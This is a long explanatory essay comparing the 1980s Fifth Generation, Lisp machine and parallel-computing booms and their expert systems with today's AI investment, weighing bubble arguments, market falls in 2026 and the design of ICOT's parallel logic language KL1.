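# What the Fifth Generation, Lisp machine and massively parallel computing booms teach about AI investment today

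## The three booms and the terms needed to follow them

Between about 1981 and 1995, governments, investors and large companies spent heavily on three connected attempts to turn artificial intelligence (AI) from a university subject into an industry. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, ran the Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of computer that could reason with facts and converse in ordinary language. American start-ups sold Lisp machines, single-user computers with processors designed to run the programming language Lisp. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for massively parallel computers, which split one job among thousands of simple processors working at once. Many of the programs backers hoped to run on this hardware were expert systems, which apply hand-written if-then rules to a narrow problem.

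All three bets had failed commercially by the mid-1990s. Funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply from the late 1980s, a slump that people in the field call an AI winter. These episodes matter again because companies are now spending far more on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and commentators draw opposite lessons from the 1980s about whether that spending is wise.

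### Expert systems

An expert system consists of a list of rules and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules from their answers, ran the rules on test cases and went back to the specialists whenever the program got a case wrong.

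*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI start-ups of the period, reproduces a rule from MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford system that helped doctors choose antibiotics. The rule is that if the patient has meningitis, the stained culture showed no organisms, the infection may be bacterial and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is responsible.

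One rule on its own does little. The useful behaviour comes from chains, in which the conclusion of one rule becomes a condition of the next. Take an invented system for a car that will not start, with four rules:

1. If the starter motor does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and is less than two years old, then the alternator is not charging it.
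3. If the alternator is not charging the battery and the drive belt is loose, then tighten the belt.
4. If the alternator is not charging the battery and the drive belt is tight, then replace the alternator.

The driver types in that the starter does not turn, the lights are dim, the battery is a year old and the belt is tight. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds to its list of facts that the battery is flat. That fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 2, so the engine adds that the alternator is not charging the battery. Rule 3 fails because the belt is tight. Rule 4 applies, so the program recommends a new alternator. Reasoning from facts to a conclusion in this way is called forward chaining. An engine can also use backward chaining, which starts from a suspected answer and works back to the facts it would need.

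In either case the program can print the rules it used, so a mechanic can check them. Designers learned early that users distrusted answers without reasons. But the program has no rule for drivers who leave their lights on overnight, so it will wrongly tell them to buy an alternator. Fixing that means changing rule 2 and checking every rule that depends on it, which is much more work with several thousand rules than with four.

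### Two languages and two kinds of computer

Lisp dates from the late 1950s and handles symbols and lists, whereas most languages of its time handled numbers. AI researchers liked it because a Lisp program can build and change its own data, and even other programs, as it runs. But Lisp ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s. A Lisp programmer doesn't have to declare in advance whether an item will be a number, a word or a list, so each item carries a tag that identifies its type, and the computer has to check the tag before every operation, even an addition. Engineers had designed those computers for languages such as Fortran, which don't need this check, and the extra instructions could make a simple addition take several times as long. Lisp programs also needed a lot of memory and regular pauses to clear out data no longer in use, and researchers usually had to share one computer among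 many people. A Lisp machine had circuits that checked the tags while the addition was under way, and it gave one user the whole computer.

In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out how to answer questions from them. A program in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, might contain two facts (Ann is a parent of Ben, Ben is a parent of Clara) and one rule (X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z). When a user asks for Clara's grandparents, the computer looks for a Y that fits both halves of the rule, finds Ben, and returns Ann. Expert systems work in a similar way, and programmers wrote them in Prolog as well as in Lisp, C and other languages. Japan's engineers built the Fifth Generation project on logic programming, partly because a computer can follow many branches of such a search at the same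 time.

That is where parallel hardware comes in. A sequential computer has one processor, which carries out one instruction after another, so the only way to speed it up is to make the processor faster. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the agency's plan for a ten-year push on AI and advanced computers, put the gain from better circuits at 20 to 30 percent a year. Its authors estimated that a vehicle steering itself by camera would need a trillion operations a second, while affordable machines managed fewer than 100 million. At that rate of improvement, closing the gap would have taken 35 to 50 years, and they wanted the vehicle by the early 1990s. (An experimental robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it rolled down a corridor.)

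A massively parallel computer can get round this for some jobs. If each processor takes its own patch of a camera image, thousands of patches get their first analysis at once. The gain shrinks when one step needs the result of another. In the car example, a thousand processors could test a thousand rules against the facts at once, but rule 2 would still have to wait for rule 1. Programmers also needed new languages and methods, and DARPA's planners admitted that practical experience with such machines was very limited.

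### How one bet fed the next

Japanese officials, companies and academics met in 1979 to plan the next decade of high technology. By Phillips's dating, the Fifth Generation project followed in 1981, with a target date of 1992. It quickly drew responses abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who developed several early expert systems and co-founded companies that sold them, presented the project as an economic threat and campaigned for a large American response. Britain set up the Alvey programme, the European Community set up ESPRIT, and American firms formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

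DARPA responded with Strategic Computing. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that shares its title with the plan, shows DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linking the idea both to the Reagan administration's military build-up and to worry in Congress about Japan. Some of the engineers involved thought the technology was ready anyway. Japan looks more like the argument that secured that much money in that year than the cause of the programme.

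DARPA spent some of the money on Lisp machines, planning to acquire 25 to 40 a year for its contractors. According to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*, the first order, in March 1984, was for 30 machines from the start-up Symbolics for $2.8 million, and by 1992 the agency had spent over $15 million on equipment this way. That was a small part of Strategic Computing, but DARPA's researchers made up a substantial share of the small market for Lisp machines. Private demand also favored these machines, because the early vendors of expert-system software commonly wrote it in Lisp.

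Parallel computers were the longer-term hope. DARPA aimed for general-purpose designs with 1,000 processors and heavily backed Thinking Machines, a young company that made the Connection Machine. Gilliam counts that machine among the agency's most prominent investments in the field.

Expert systems were much of the reason for buying both. The 1983 plan describes them as "perhaps the most stunning" of the recent advances, and the planners wanted systems of 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second, which they expected to require massive parallelism. XCON, the industry's showpiece, which the computer maker DEC used to configure customers' orders, had 480 rules in its first release. Feigenbaum maintained that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a good professional. If he was right, most expert systems did not need a supercomputer, and the case for parallel machines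 rested mainly on vision, speech and a few very large military systems.

Phillips, Haigh and Good Science Project supply most of the dates in this timeline.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Twenty-one founders, most of them from MIT's AI laboratory, form Symbolics to sell Lisp machines |
| 1981 | Japan starts the Fifth Generation project |
| 1983 | Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck publish *The Fifth Generation*; Britain starts Alvey; DARPA issues its Strategic Computing plan in October |
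| 1984 | DARPA makes its first bulk purchase of Lisp machines; AI researchers publicly discuss the risk of an "AI winter" |
| 1985 | DARPA's spending on Lisp machines passes $8 million |
| 1986 | DARPA's researchers now mostly ask for general-purpose workstations, at a third or a quarter of the price |
| 1987 | DARPA gives up its self-driving land vehicle, one of the programme's main demonstrations |
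| 1992 | The Fifth Generation project reaches its target year short of its goals |
| 1993 | Strategic Computing ends; DARPA has turned from machine intelligence to "high performance computing" |
| 1994 | Thinking Machines files for bankruptcy protection; MCC begins to come apart |

### Who paid, and how much

MITI put several hundred million dollars into the Fifth Generation project over about a decade. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman. It had estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

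Venture capital was invested on a smaller scale, at least in software. The figures in Phillips for the four best-known expert-system companies (Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Inference) add up to $72 million raised by 1986. Some of that came from the stock market and from customers such as Ford and Lockheed rather than from venture investors.

Large firms' spending is the hardest to estimate, because much of it went on staff in their own AI groups. Their joint venture MCC gives some idea of the scale. Haigh says it provided 400 researchers and more than $500 million for a single project, Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge for a computer. Those figures look more like totals for the whole consortium, but either way the spending was in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

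Published totals for "the AI industry" of the 1980s are unreliable. Phillips found that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year, and could offer only a rough average. The numbers probably differed partly because people counted different things. A total might or might not include hardware, consulting, government contracts or the salaries of in-house teams. Forecasts were even less reliable. In 1986, projections of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips compares these with actual revenues of around $400 million, but doesn't tie that figure firmly to one year. Sales of expert systems alone were $74 million in 1985, and were forecast in 1986 to reach $800 million by 1990. Any claim that the industry shrank by some percentage therefore depends a good deal on which starting figure is used.

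### When a lost bet counts as misallocation

Misallocation here means putting money or people to a use that looked worse than the alternatives, given what could be known at the time. A failed investment is therefore not always a misallocation. Suppose a venture has one chance in five of returning ten times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. It will usually fail, but it is still a good bet because the average return is twice the stake. Someone who sees only the failure cannot tell this venture from a foolish one. Reckless investments also sometimes make money, so a success doesn't prove that the decision was sound.

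Relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. Both technologies began as bold ideas of disputed practicality and produced impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both. Database companies thrived, Oracle above all, while the market for expert-system software collapsed. Haigh attributes the collapse to most customers' inability to build the skills to use expert systems well. An investor in 1981 would have had trouble telling the two technologies' prospects apart. It should have been easier by 1986, when customers were visibly struggling, so how we judge an investor's decision can depend on the year it was made.

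DARPA's Lisp machine purchases show how hard the test is to apply even with good records, because invoices don't record the reasoning behind a purchase. Most of the money bought hardware that was close to obsolete within a couple of years. In 1983 the agency's own managers expected computing to improve by orders of magnitude, and they were funding some of that improvement themselves. But they let AI researchers, who followed hardware less closely, choose what to buy. Good Science Project reasonably leaves the verdict open. If the managers saw the risk and thought $15 million was a fair price for getting researchers to work early, they made a sensible bet and lost it. If they simply trusted the researchers' view of where hardware was going, they failed to use better information they already had, which is much closer to misallocation.

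### Whether there was an earlier winter

Popular histories often describe two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the first did not happen. The usual story begins with a 1973 report in which the mathematician James Lighthill attacked British AI research, and continues with tighter conditions on DARPA's grants in the United States. Haigh checks this story against the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared and 3,500 by mid-1978, while its parent society grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978.

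This is good evidence about interest but weaker evidence about money, because a researcher could join SIGART without holding a grant. Haigh concedes that the few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA contracts may well have suffered. Phillips, who interviewed people from those circles, reports that DARPA's support for AI was declining by the late 1970s. The two accounts are compatible, since funding could tighten at the elite laboratories while the field as a whole kept growing. On that reading, the first full AI winter was the slump that began in the late 1980s, when money and interest fell together, and claims of a regular cycle of AI booms and busts rest on fewer cases than the popular histories suggest.

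## Three views of what the 1980s say about AI investment now

People use the 1980s to forecast how the present AI boom will end, although one clear AI winter is little evidence to go on. Some expect this boom to end as the 1980s one did. Others think investors may well lose their money but the public will still benefit overall, because speculation pays for things that no careful investor would build. A third group doubts that the 1980s are much of a guide, since expert systems never had nearly as many users or sales as AI has today.

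### The pattern is repeating

In this view, a boom begins when researchers and companies attract money by promising more than their systems can do. It ends when customers find out and funders abandon good projects along with bad ones. In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst-case ending to a conference of AI researchers. Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up would fail, and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". McDermott thought this unlikely, but Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, judges that by the end of the decade it was happening just as he had described.

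Like McDermott, Clocksin saw trouble during the boom. In *Giving 'em the Business*, a review of a 1984 book on commercial AI, Clocksin complained that enthusiasts in the 1960s had raised expectations "impossible to satisfy" and that the new promotion of expert systems was no less fervent.

Haigh updated the argument in February 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, also in Communications of the ACM. He attributes the current boom to "faith" that companies can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) by building bigger language models, rather than to "proven savings or actual productivity growth". Even if the technology works as promised, he writes, "investors will surely be disappointed". His examples of such investors are the Europeans who overbuilt American railways in the 1800s and the people who briefly made Cisco, a networking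 equipment maker, the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Cisco's sales and profits are higher now than they were then, but it is no longer among the 50 most valuable companies.

Railways and the internet both succeeded, so these examples support the narrower claim that shareholders will lose money, not the claim that funding for AI will dry up in another winter. Haigh also concedes substantial differences between the two eras. In a table comparing them, he describes the older AI as mostly academic, government-funded and rarely applied outside the laboratory, and today's as mostly commercial, investor-funded and widely applied by the big technology companies.

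In 2026 the argument that AI is a bubble rests more on finance than on doubts about the technology. Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026) is a conversation, recorded on 12 November, between the economists Paul Krugman, Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman. Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, calls AI "probably a bubble". He found that current and planned spending by the big cloud companies and AI labs far exceeded the earnings he could plausibly project for them. When he first published on this in October 2025, most of the money came from the companies' own cash flow. Now they also borrow heavily, which worries him more. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN, "It's already a bubble," as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*.

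Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, uses a statistical test from his investment firm, GMO, which calls something a bubble once its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-run trend. If prices varied around the trend in a bell curve, that would happen only about 2 percent of the time. GMO studied more than 300 such episodes and found a few in which the world had changed, including oil after 1970. Grantham concludes that "sooner or later, the bubble will burst". But he applies the test to the whole US stock market rather than to AI, and it doesn't predict when the bubble will burst.

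The missing date is a weakness, as Furman's record shows. He called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when the stock market valued it above Ford and General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000 percent and would have to fall by about 95 percent to return to their price at the time.

A few people still base their argument mainly on the technology. Servaas Storm, an economist writing for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, holds that the labs' bet on reaching AGI with ever more data centres and chips "is already going bad", and that AI products will remain too unreliable for high-stakes work. Such claims become outdated quickly. In November 2025 Michigan Public (2025) quoted the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, now a research fellow at MIT, as saying that the pace of improvement had "more or less ground to a halt", but models have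 improved a great deal since.

The investor Ruchir Sharma's version does not depend on the technology failing. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), he argues that investors have overpaid and hold too much, and that companies have built and borrowed too much. He expects leases and other liabilities kept off the balance sheet to add about $3 trillion in debt over the next decade. Central banks often ended earlier booms by raising interest rates, but Sharma thinks bond investors may end this one by demanding higher returns from governments that have borrowed too much. He expects a few of some 70,000 AI start-ups to survive and carry the technology forward, though productivity gains may take decades to appear.

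### Investors lose and the public gains

Sharma's ending is close to what some economists and investors defend. Suppose a fibre-optic line costs $100 million to lay, will earn its owner $60 million, and will be worth a further $200 million to the people who later use it. A careful investor won't build it, but one who is caught up in a boom and expects to earn $300 million will. That investor loses $40 million, and the line's later users gain $200 million.

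The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known historical account of this idea in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She described five technological revolutions since the 1770s. In each one, speculators rush to fund new infrastructure, a crash follows, and the technology then spreads through the economy over a longer, calmer period in which most people benefit.

William Janeway, an economist and veteran technology investor, calls such episodes "productive bubbles". His *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (2025) gives railways, electricity and the internet as examples. The companies that built the infrastructure went bust, but "no one tore up the railroad tracks". To judge whether a bubble will turn out this way, he asks whether the assets investors are bidding for could raise productivity if widely used, and whether the money comes mainly from shares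 rather than debt. Debt matters because when borrowers can't repay, the losses spread to banks and then to everyone else. The internet bubble of the late 1990s passed both tests and did modest economic damage, while the housing bubble of 2004 to 2007 failed both.

*Boom* (2024), a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, instead distinguishes bubbles by what investors believe. In its definition, which Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* reproduces, investors in an "inflection-driven" bubble decide that the future will be very different from the past, as early buyers of Amazon shares did. Hobart and Huber think such bubbles do less harm and more lasting good than "mean-reversion" bubbles, such as subprime mortgages. The definition is too broad because it also fits the backers of expert systems and the Fifth Generation, who expected a very different future but were wrong about when it would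 come.

Bernstein also belongs in this camp. *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* (Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang, 2026) separates constructive bubbles from destructive ones and suggests how governments and financial institutions could limit the harm from the destructive kind. Someone can consistently think that AI is probably a bubble and that some bubbles are worth having. Venture investors make the point more optimistically. *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on a December 2025 conference where Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures and Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures spoke. Its headline quotes the line that "bubbles are good for innovation". People who raise money for start-ups have an interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make it wrong.

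Janeway has been thinking about AI and speculation for more than forty years. He is the same investment banker whom Phillips quotes from an MIT colloquium on the business uses of AI, telling the audience that "only some pieces" of AI's future should be financed. His own website carries the full talk, Janeway's *Financing The Future* (1982), which he gave as a partner in F. Eberstadt & Co., the Wall Street firm that sponsored the event with MIT. In an interview with Rebellion Research he names the same firm as his way into banking. (Phillips dates the colloquium to 1983 and Janeway to 1982.)

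Phillips's quotation changes the meaning of Janeway's line by leaving out the words "as I have defined the process". Janeway had defined that process as private investment for a return. He wanted much of the remaining research to stay in the laboratory at public expense, with the results free to all. So he was saying who should pay for AI research, not dismissing most of it as a waste of money.

Other parts of the talk have aged well. Janeway told the audience that the hot market for new shares would destroy itself. He foresaw that researchers might react to the hype by once again passing off AI breakthroughs as ordinary computer science. He also thought society was harmed when researchers bent their work to attract speculative money. Defenders of productive bubbles tend to leave out this harm, which affects the public as well as investors and presumably gets worse as a bubble grows.

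The argument also depends on the assets lasting until someone finds a good use for them, and Janeway's examples involve long waits. Construction of the first American railway began in 1828, but the first large mail-order business, which depended on railways, began in 1872. Edison opened his power station in 1882, but electricity transformed factory productivity only in the 1930s. Amazon was founded 22 years after the first demonstration of the internet's forerunner. Track and cable can stay useful for that long, but DARPA's Lisp machines could not, which helps to explain why the 1980s AI boom seldom appears on lists of productive bubbles.

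Janeway hasn't decided where AI belongs. In November 2025 he noted that most of the money still came from big technology companies' cash reserves, but that borrowing had begun, including a debt package of about $38 billion for Oracle. He also doubted the technology, because a system that predicts the next word will inevitably make random errors. He thought there was little time to show that language models were valuable before the bills came due.

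### The 1980s are a poor guide

Phillips found that companies used very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s. The same is hard to say of AI now, since even Sharma accepts that it has spread faster and further than any other innovation since the industrial revolution.

In March 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson argued against historical forecasts because something unprecedented has "no track record" that points to a likely outcome. He argues that the revenue of AI companies in 2026 makes AI a rare exception to Perez's pattern. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Harvard Business School professor David Yoffie said that "no company in history has grown so big, so fast". No AI company of the 1980s came close to that. Yoffie also warned that investors would now expect the growth to continue, so his remark supports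 the claim that AI is different but doesn't justify the valuation.

In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, Charles Ferguson (2026) says he thinks economists in particular are missing what is happening with AI. He accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision", though he also considers most young technologists too optimistic about AI's benefits.

These arguments work well against a comparison with expert systems but much less well against one with the internet, which had mass use and fast growth in 1999 and still ruined many of its investors. Krugman points out that the companies that spent the most in the dot-com years captured little of the gain. Furman describes how this could happen again. A search engine or a social network can end up with most of its market, but a customer can easily move from Claude to ChatGPT. And as models improve, older and cheaper ones become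 good enough for most purposes, much as most drivers have no use for a car that goes 1,000 miles an hour.

Furman nevertheless hesitates to call AI a bubble because of what he calls "small probabilities of infinity". If control of most of the world's economy were worth $100 trillion to a company's owners, a 1.5 percent chance of getting it would be worth $1.5 trillion. On these invented numbers, that chance alone would justify Anthropic's valuation. The same calculation makes the one-in-five venture a good bet even though it usually fails. But nobody can estimate so small a chance, and if it were 0.15 percent, it would be worth only a tenth as much. Because the argument can support almost any price, it doesn't much help an investor decide what to pay. Most people would also find the outcome it counts as a prize alarming.

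Some people in the industry find AI's success alarming. According to Haigh, founders and funders including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei have said that AI research has a high probability of ending humanity, yet they still treat it as worth pursuing. In 2023 hundreds of machine-learning experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If they are right, extinction is a greater concern than lost investments, and studying the 1980s mostly prepares people for the wrong problem.

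Haigh regards such warnings as a form of hype, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Events in September 2026 make that slightly harder to believe. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell by 147 points after AI executives, including the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development. Marketing doesn't usually push down share prices. But this is weak evidence, because the fall was well under one percent and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time.

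### Three ways for a boom to end

The AI researcher Ted Senator compares language models with expert systems in *Implications for AI Research* (2026), a paper for the main American AI conference. He proposes a simple model in which a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion.

Disillusionment follows when people expect far too much. Funding dries up, companies close their pilot projects, and researchers stop using the term AI in their proposals. Senator classes expert systems as a case of disillusionment, and people who see the pattern repeating expect the same outcome now.

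In the realism scenario, the bubble deflates slowly. Users learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component of larger systems. Senator hopes for this and calls it the best case. None of the three camps really predicts it, although Furman's point that older models are good enough suggests something similar.

In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did, so the boom was justified. Senator calls this outcome "not inconceivable" for language models, and people who think the 1980s are a poor guide expect it. He reserves "best case" for realism, which makes sense because his other worries include a superhuman intelligence that threatens humanity and an arms race in which companies release products without understanding the risks.

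Senator's scheme has no separate category for productive bubbles. He uses the internet as an example of an explosion, and it is also one of Janeway's examples of a bubble that burst. Both descriptions are correct, because Senator classifies what happens to the technology, and investors can lose heavily on a technology that goes on to change the world. His history of expert systems blurs the categories further, because the technology seems to have reached realism after a crash. Following the disillusionment, database companies such as Oracle built rule-based processing into their products, where it became an ordinary feature.

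### Total investment in 1985 and in 2024

Senator puts investment in the expert-system boom at about $1 billion in 1985. He cites Stanford's AI Index for the 2024 figure of over $252 billion in corporate AI investment. He does not adjust for inflation, though US consumer prices nearly tripled between the two years. The US economy grew almost sevenfold in nominal terms over the same period.

| | 1985 | 2024 | Ratio |
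|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in dollars of the time | $1 billion | $252 billion | 252 |
| In 2024 dollars | $2.9 billion | $252 billion | about 86 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.02% | 0.9% | about 37 |

The two figures count different things. The AI Index adds up deals around the world: private investment in AI companies, acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes and sales of shares to the public. An acquisition may only move an existing company from one owner to another, so the total overstates the new money. It also leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Google spend on their own data centres, which makes it far too low as a measure of the whole boom. (Thompson cites a forecast of more than $700 billion in private spending on AI for 2026.)

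Senator gives no source for the 1985 figure and does not say exactly what it covers. Popular histories use the same number for what corporations spent on AI, mostly on their own in-house departments. If that is the origin, the table compares customers' spending on staff and tools in 1985 with investors' purchases of stakes in suppliers in 2024. Its ratios are therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Today's boom is tens of times larger, even after adjusting for the larger economy.

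Research attention has shifted on a similar scale, and very quickly. Senator counted eight papers with "expert" in the title at the first AAAI conference in 1980, and nine in 1982. Papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

Although the size of AI investment doesn't show whether the money is well spent, it raises both the revenue that AI companies need and the damage a crash could do. Losing the entire 1985 sum would barely have affected the national economy.

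### The share falls of autumn 2026

In late October investors began to sell. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) describes a week in which Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost 13 percent in a day, its worst ever, and the chipmaker Intel lost 29 percent, also a record. Amazon reported a steep drop in the cash left after its investments. The Nasdaq index had its worst month in more than a year.

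A second wave of selling came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the main index of chip shares fell by as much as 11.2 percent during the day. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 9 percent, its rival AMD 15 percent, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 12 percent. Investors worried about financing, returns and politics. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the falls to voters' rejection of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028.

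The chip index lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen by more than a tenth in two consecutive months (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It climbed back above 10,000 on 3 December, then dropped 6.4 percent the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). But it had risen so much earlier in the year that it was still 35.9 percent above its end-2025 level after a drop on 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*), and up by roughly a third after the fall of 4 December.

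Someone who expects a repeat of the 1980s can read this as the moment when investors start asking for returns. Amazon's shrinking cash fits that reading, as does Landymore's report that business customers, shocked by their bills, have capped their spending on AI tools or begun to mix in cheaper Chinese models.

A defender of productive bubbles would worry more about debt than share prices, because shareholders can absorb a large loss without bringing down a bank. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. By Janeway's test, that is a worse sign than the 9 percent fall in Nvidia's share price.

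People who think the 1980s are a poor guide can point to the reasons for the falls. Alphabet suffered partly because people were using its AI search instead of ordinary search, which earns more from advertising. Intel expected weak sales of personal computers because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. In both cases, demand for AI hurt an older business. Much of the November sell-off was due to voters who didn't want data centres near them, which is also weak evidence of whether the products work. People who fear AI's success might even welcome slower construction.

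The falls in share prices do little to show which view is right, so other evidence is needed. Prices reflect what investors expect, and those expectations change for many reasons. Chip shares also collapsed in 2008, in a banking crisis that had nothing to do with the usefulness of chips, and they later recovered.

### The questions that divide them

Five disagreements do most of the work, and each has a counterpart in the 1980s.

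- Does a rival's spending justify one's own? Fear of Japan opened budgets in Washington, London and Brussels, and fear of losing a race does the same now. Janeway complained in his MIT talk that national security gave AI "the cover under which our society escapes from the calculus of capitalism". If a race is real and the winner takes everything, escaping that calculus may be sensible. If the rival is failing too, it is a way to copy a mistake.
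- Do the products do useful work? People who expect a repeat think that claims have again run ahead of use. Their opponents think use is the very thing that has changed. Companies can test this in a way they can't test a share price, by comparing what gets done with and without the tools.
- Does the hardware keep its value? The case for productive bubbles needs assets that outlive their owners. It is strong if data centres resemble railway track and weak if they resemble Lisp machines.
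- Who is paying? Sales to customers who use a product and pay from their own earnings support the claim that AI is different. Sales that a supplier has itself financed, or that depend on one government agency, support it much less. Debt matters here as well, because it decides who bears the losses.
- What does a bust destroy? If a crash only makes shareholders poorer, the public can afford to be relaxed about it. McDermott's fear was that it would also end good research and scatter the people doing it, and in that case the public loses something that cheap second-hand computers won't replace.

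## Does a rival's spending show that a bet is sound? Japan's Fifth Generation project

Foreign governments began to copy the Fifth Generation project before Japan had built any part of it. They were reacting to a plan and to the reputation of the ministry behind it.

A rival's spending can count in favour of a bet in two ways. The rival may know something that suggests the technology will work. Or the technology may be so valuable that it is worth pursuing to keep a rival from having it alone, even if it will probably fail. The rival's decision is weak evidence if it would probably have spent the money even on an infeasible technology. Suppose an official in 1982 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that reasoning computers are feasible, and that Japan's trade ministry, MITI, would fund them with a probability of 80 percent if they were feasible and 60 percent if they were not. News of the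 project should then raise the official's estimate only from 50 to 57 percent. Fear of being left behind also makes sense only if the rival has a real chance of succeeding.

### From a committee to an institute

MITI gave the planning to JIPDEC, a non-profit body that promoted information processing with support from government and industry. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners. Between 1979 and 1981, about a hundred committee members held well over a hundred meetings. They considered supercomputers for science, better workstations and large databases, and by the end of 1980 they had settled on a parallel computer that would draw inferences from stored knowledge. They presented the proposal to Japanese and foreign specialists at a conference in October 1981.

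MITI had not tried anything quite like the Fifth Generation before. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, describes two decades of joint projects in which Japanese manufacturers mostly tried to match IBM. IBM twice pulled ahead again with a new series of computers, but by about 1980 the manufacturers had more or less caught up. Unlike them, the Fifth Generation's engineers had no existing machine to show that what they planned could be built.

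Work began in April 1982 at a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Eight manufacturers lent it engineers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. ICOT had 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 by the end of 1990. In its first ten years 184 people worked there, all of them under 35. MITI had wanted the companies to match its funding, but they contributed only people, whom the government also paid for. Ray cites the management scholar Michael Cusumano, who found that only the company building the hardware was enthusiastic. Foreign governments might have paid more attention to the fact that the firms best placed to judge the project's commercial value wouldn't put their own money into it.

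The researchers chose logic programming because they hoped to use it at every level of the system. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes inference from a store of knowledge as the central function of future computers. A logic language would express the knowledge, and engineers would design the hardware to run that language directly. The researchers also expected logic programs to suit parallel hardware, since they don't need a fixed order of steps.

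The plan had three stages. From 1982 to 1984 ICOT developed basic tools, including a workstation called PSI that ran a form of Prolog on a single processor. From 1985 to 1988 it built small and medium-sized subsystems. The last stage was for the full prototype. MITI planned three years for this stage, extended it to four, and then paid for two more years of follow-on work.

### How a parallel inference machine divides a program

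Prolog tries its rules in order. If a line of reasoning fails, the computer backs up to its last choice and tries the next rule. The language had no built-in way to run several processes at once, which Furukawa calls a serious problem for the project. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, designed a replacement called Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of ICOT's language, KL1.

Suppose a KL1 program has to count Ann's descendants, and Ann has two children, Ben and Bea. The main rule is that a person has one descendant for each child, plus all of that child's descendants. The machine would proceed roughly like this:

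1. One processor receives a single goal, which is to count Ann's descendants.
2. It applies the rule and replaces that goal with three smaller ones: count Ben's descendants, count Bea's, and add the two answers plus two.
3. It keeps the addition and sends the two counts to other processors. Each count comes with a blank for its answer.
4. The addition can't start while the blanks are empty, so the first processor sets it aside and does other work.
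5. The other processors apply the same rule to Ben and Bea, and pass on further goals if either has children.
6. Each processor fills in its blank when it finishes. Once both blanks are full, the addition goes ahead.

The programmer doesn't have to specify when each step happens, because the blanks determine that. But someone still has to decide where each goal should run. For goals as small as these, sending one to another processor would take longer than the counting itself. KL1 programmers could add notes assigning goals to processors, and if they divided the work badly, much of the machine sat idle.

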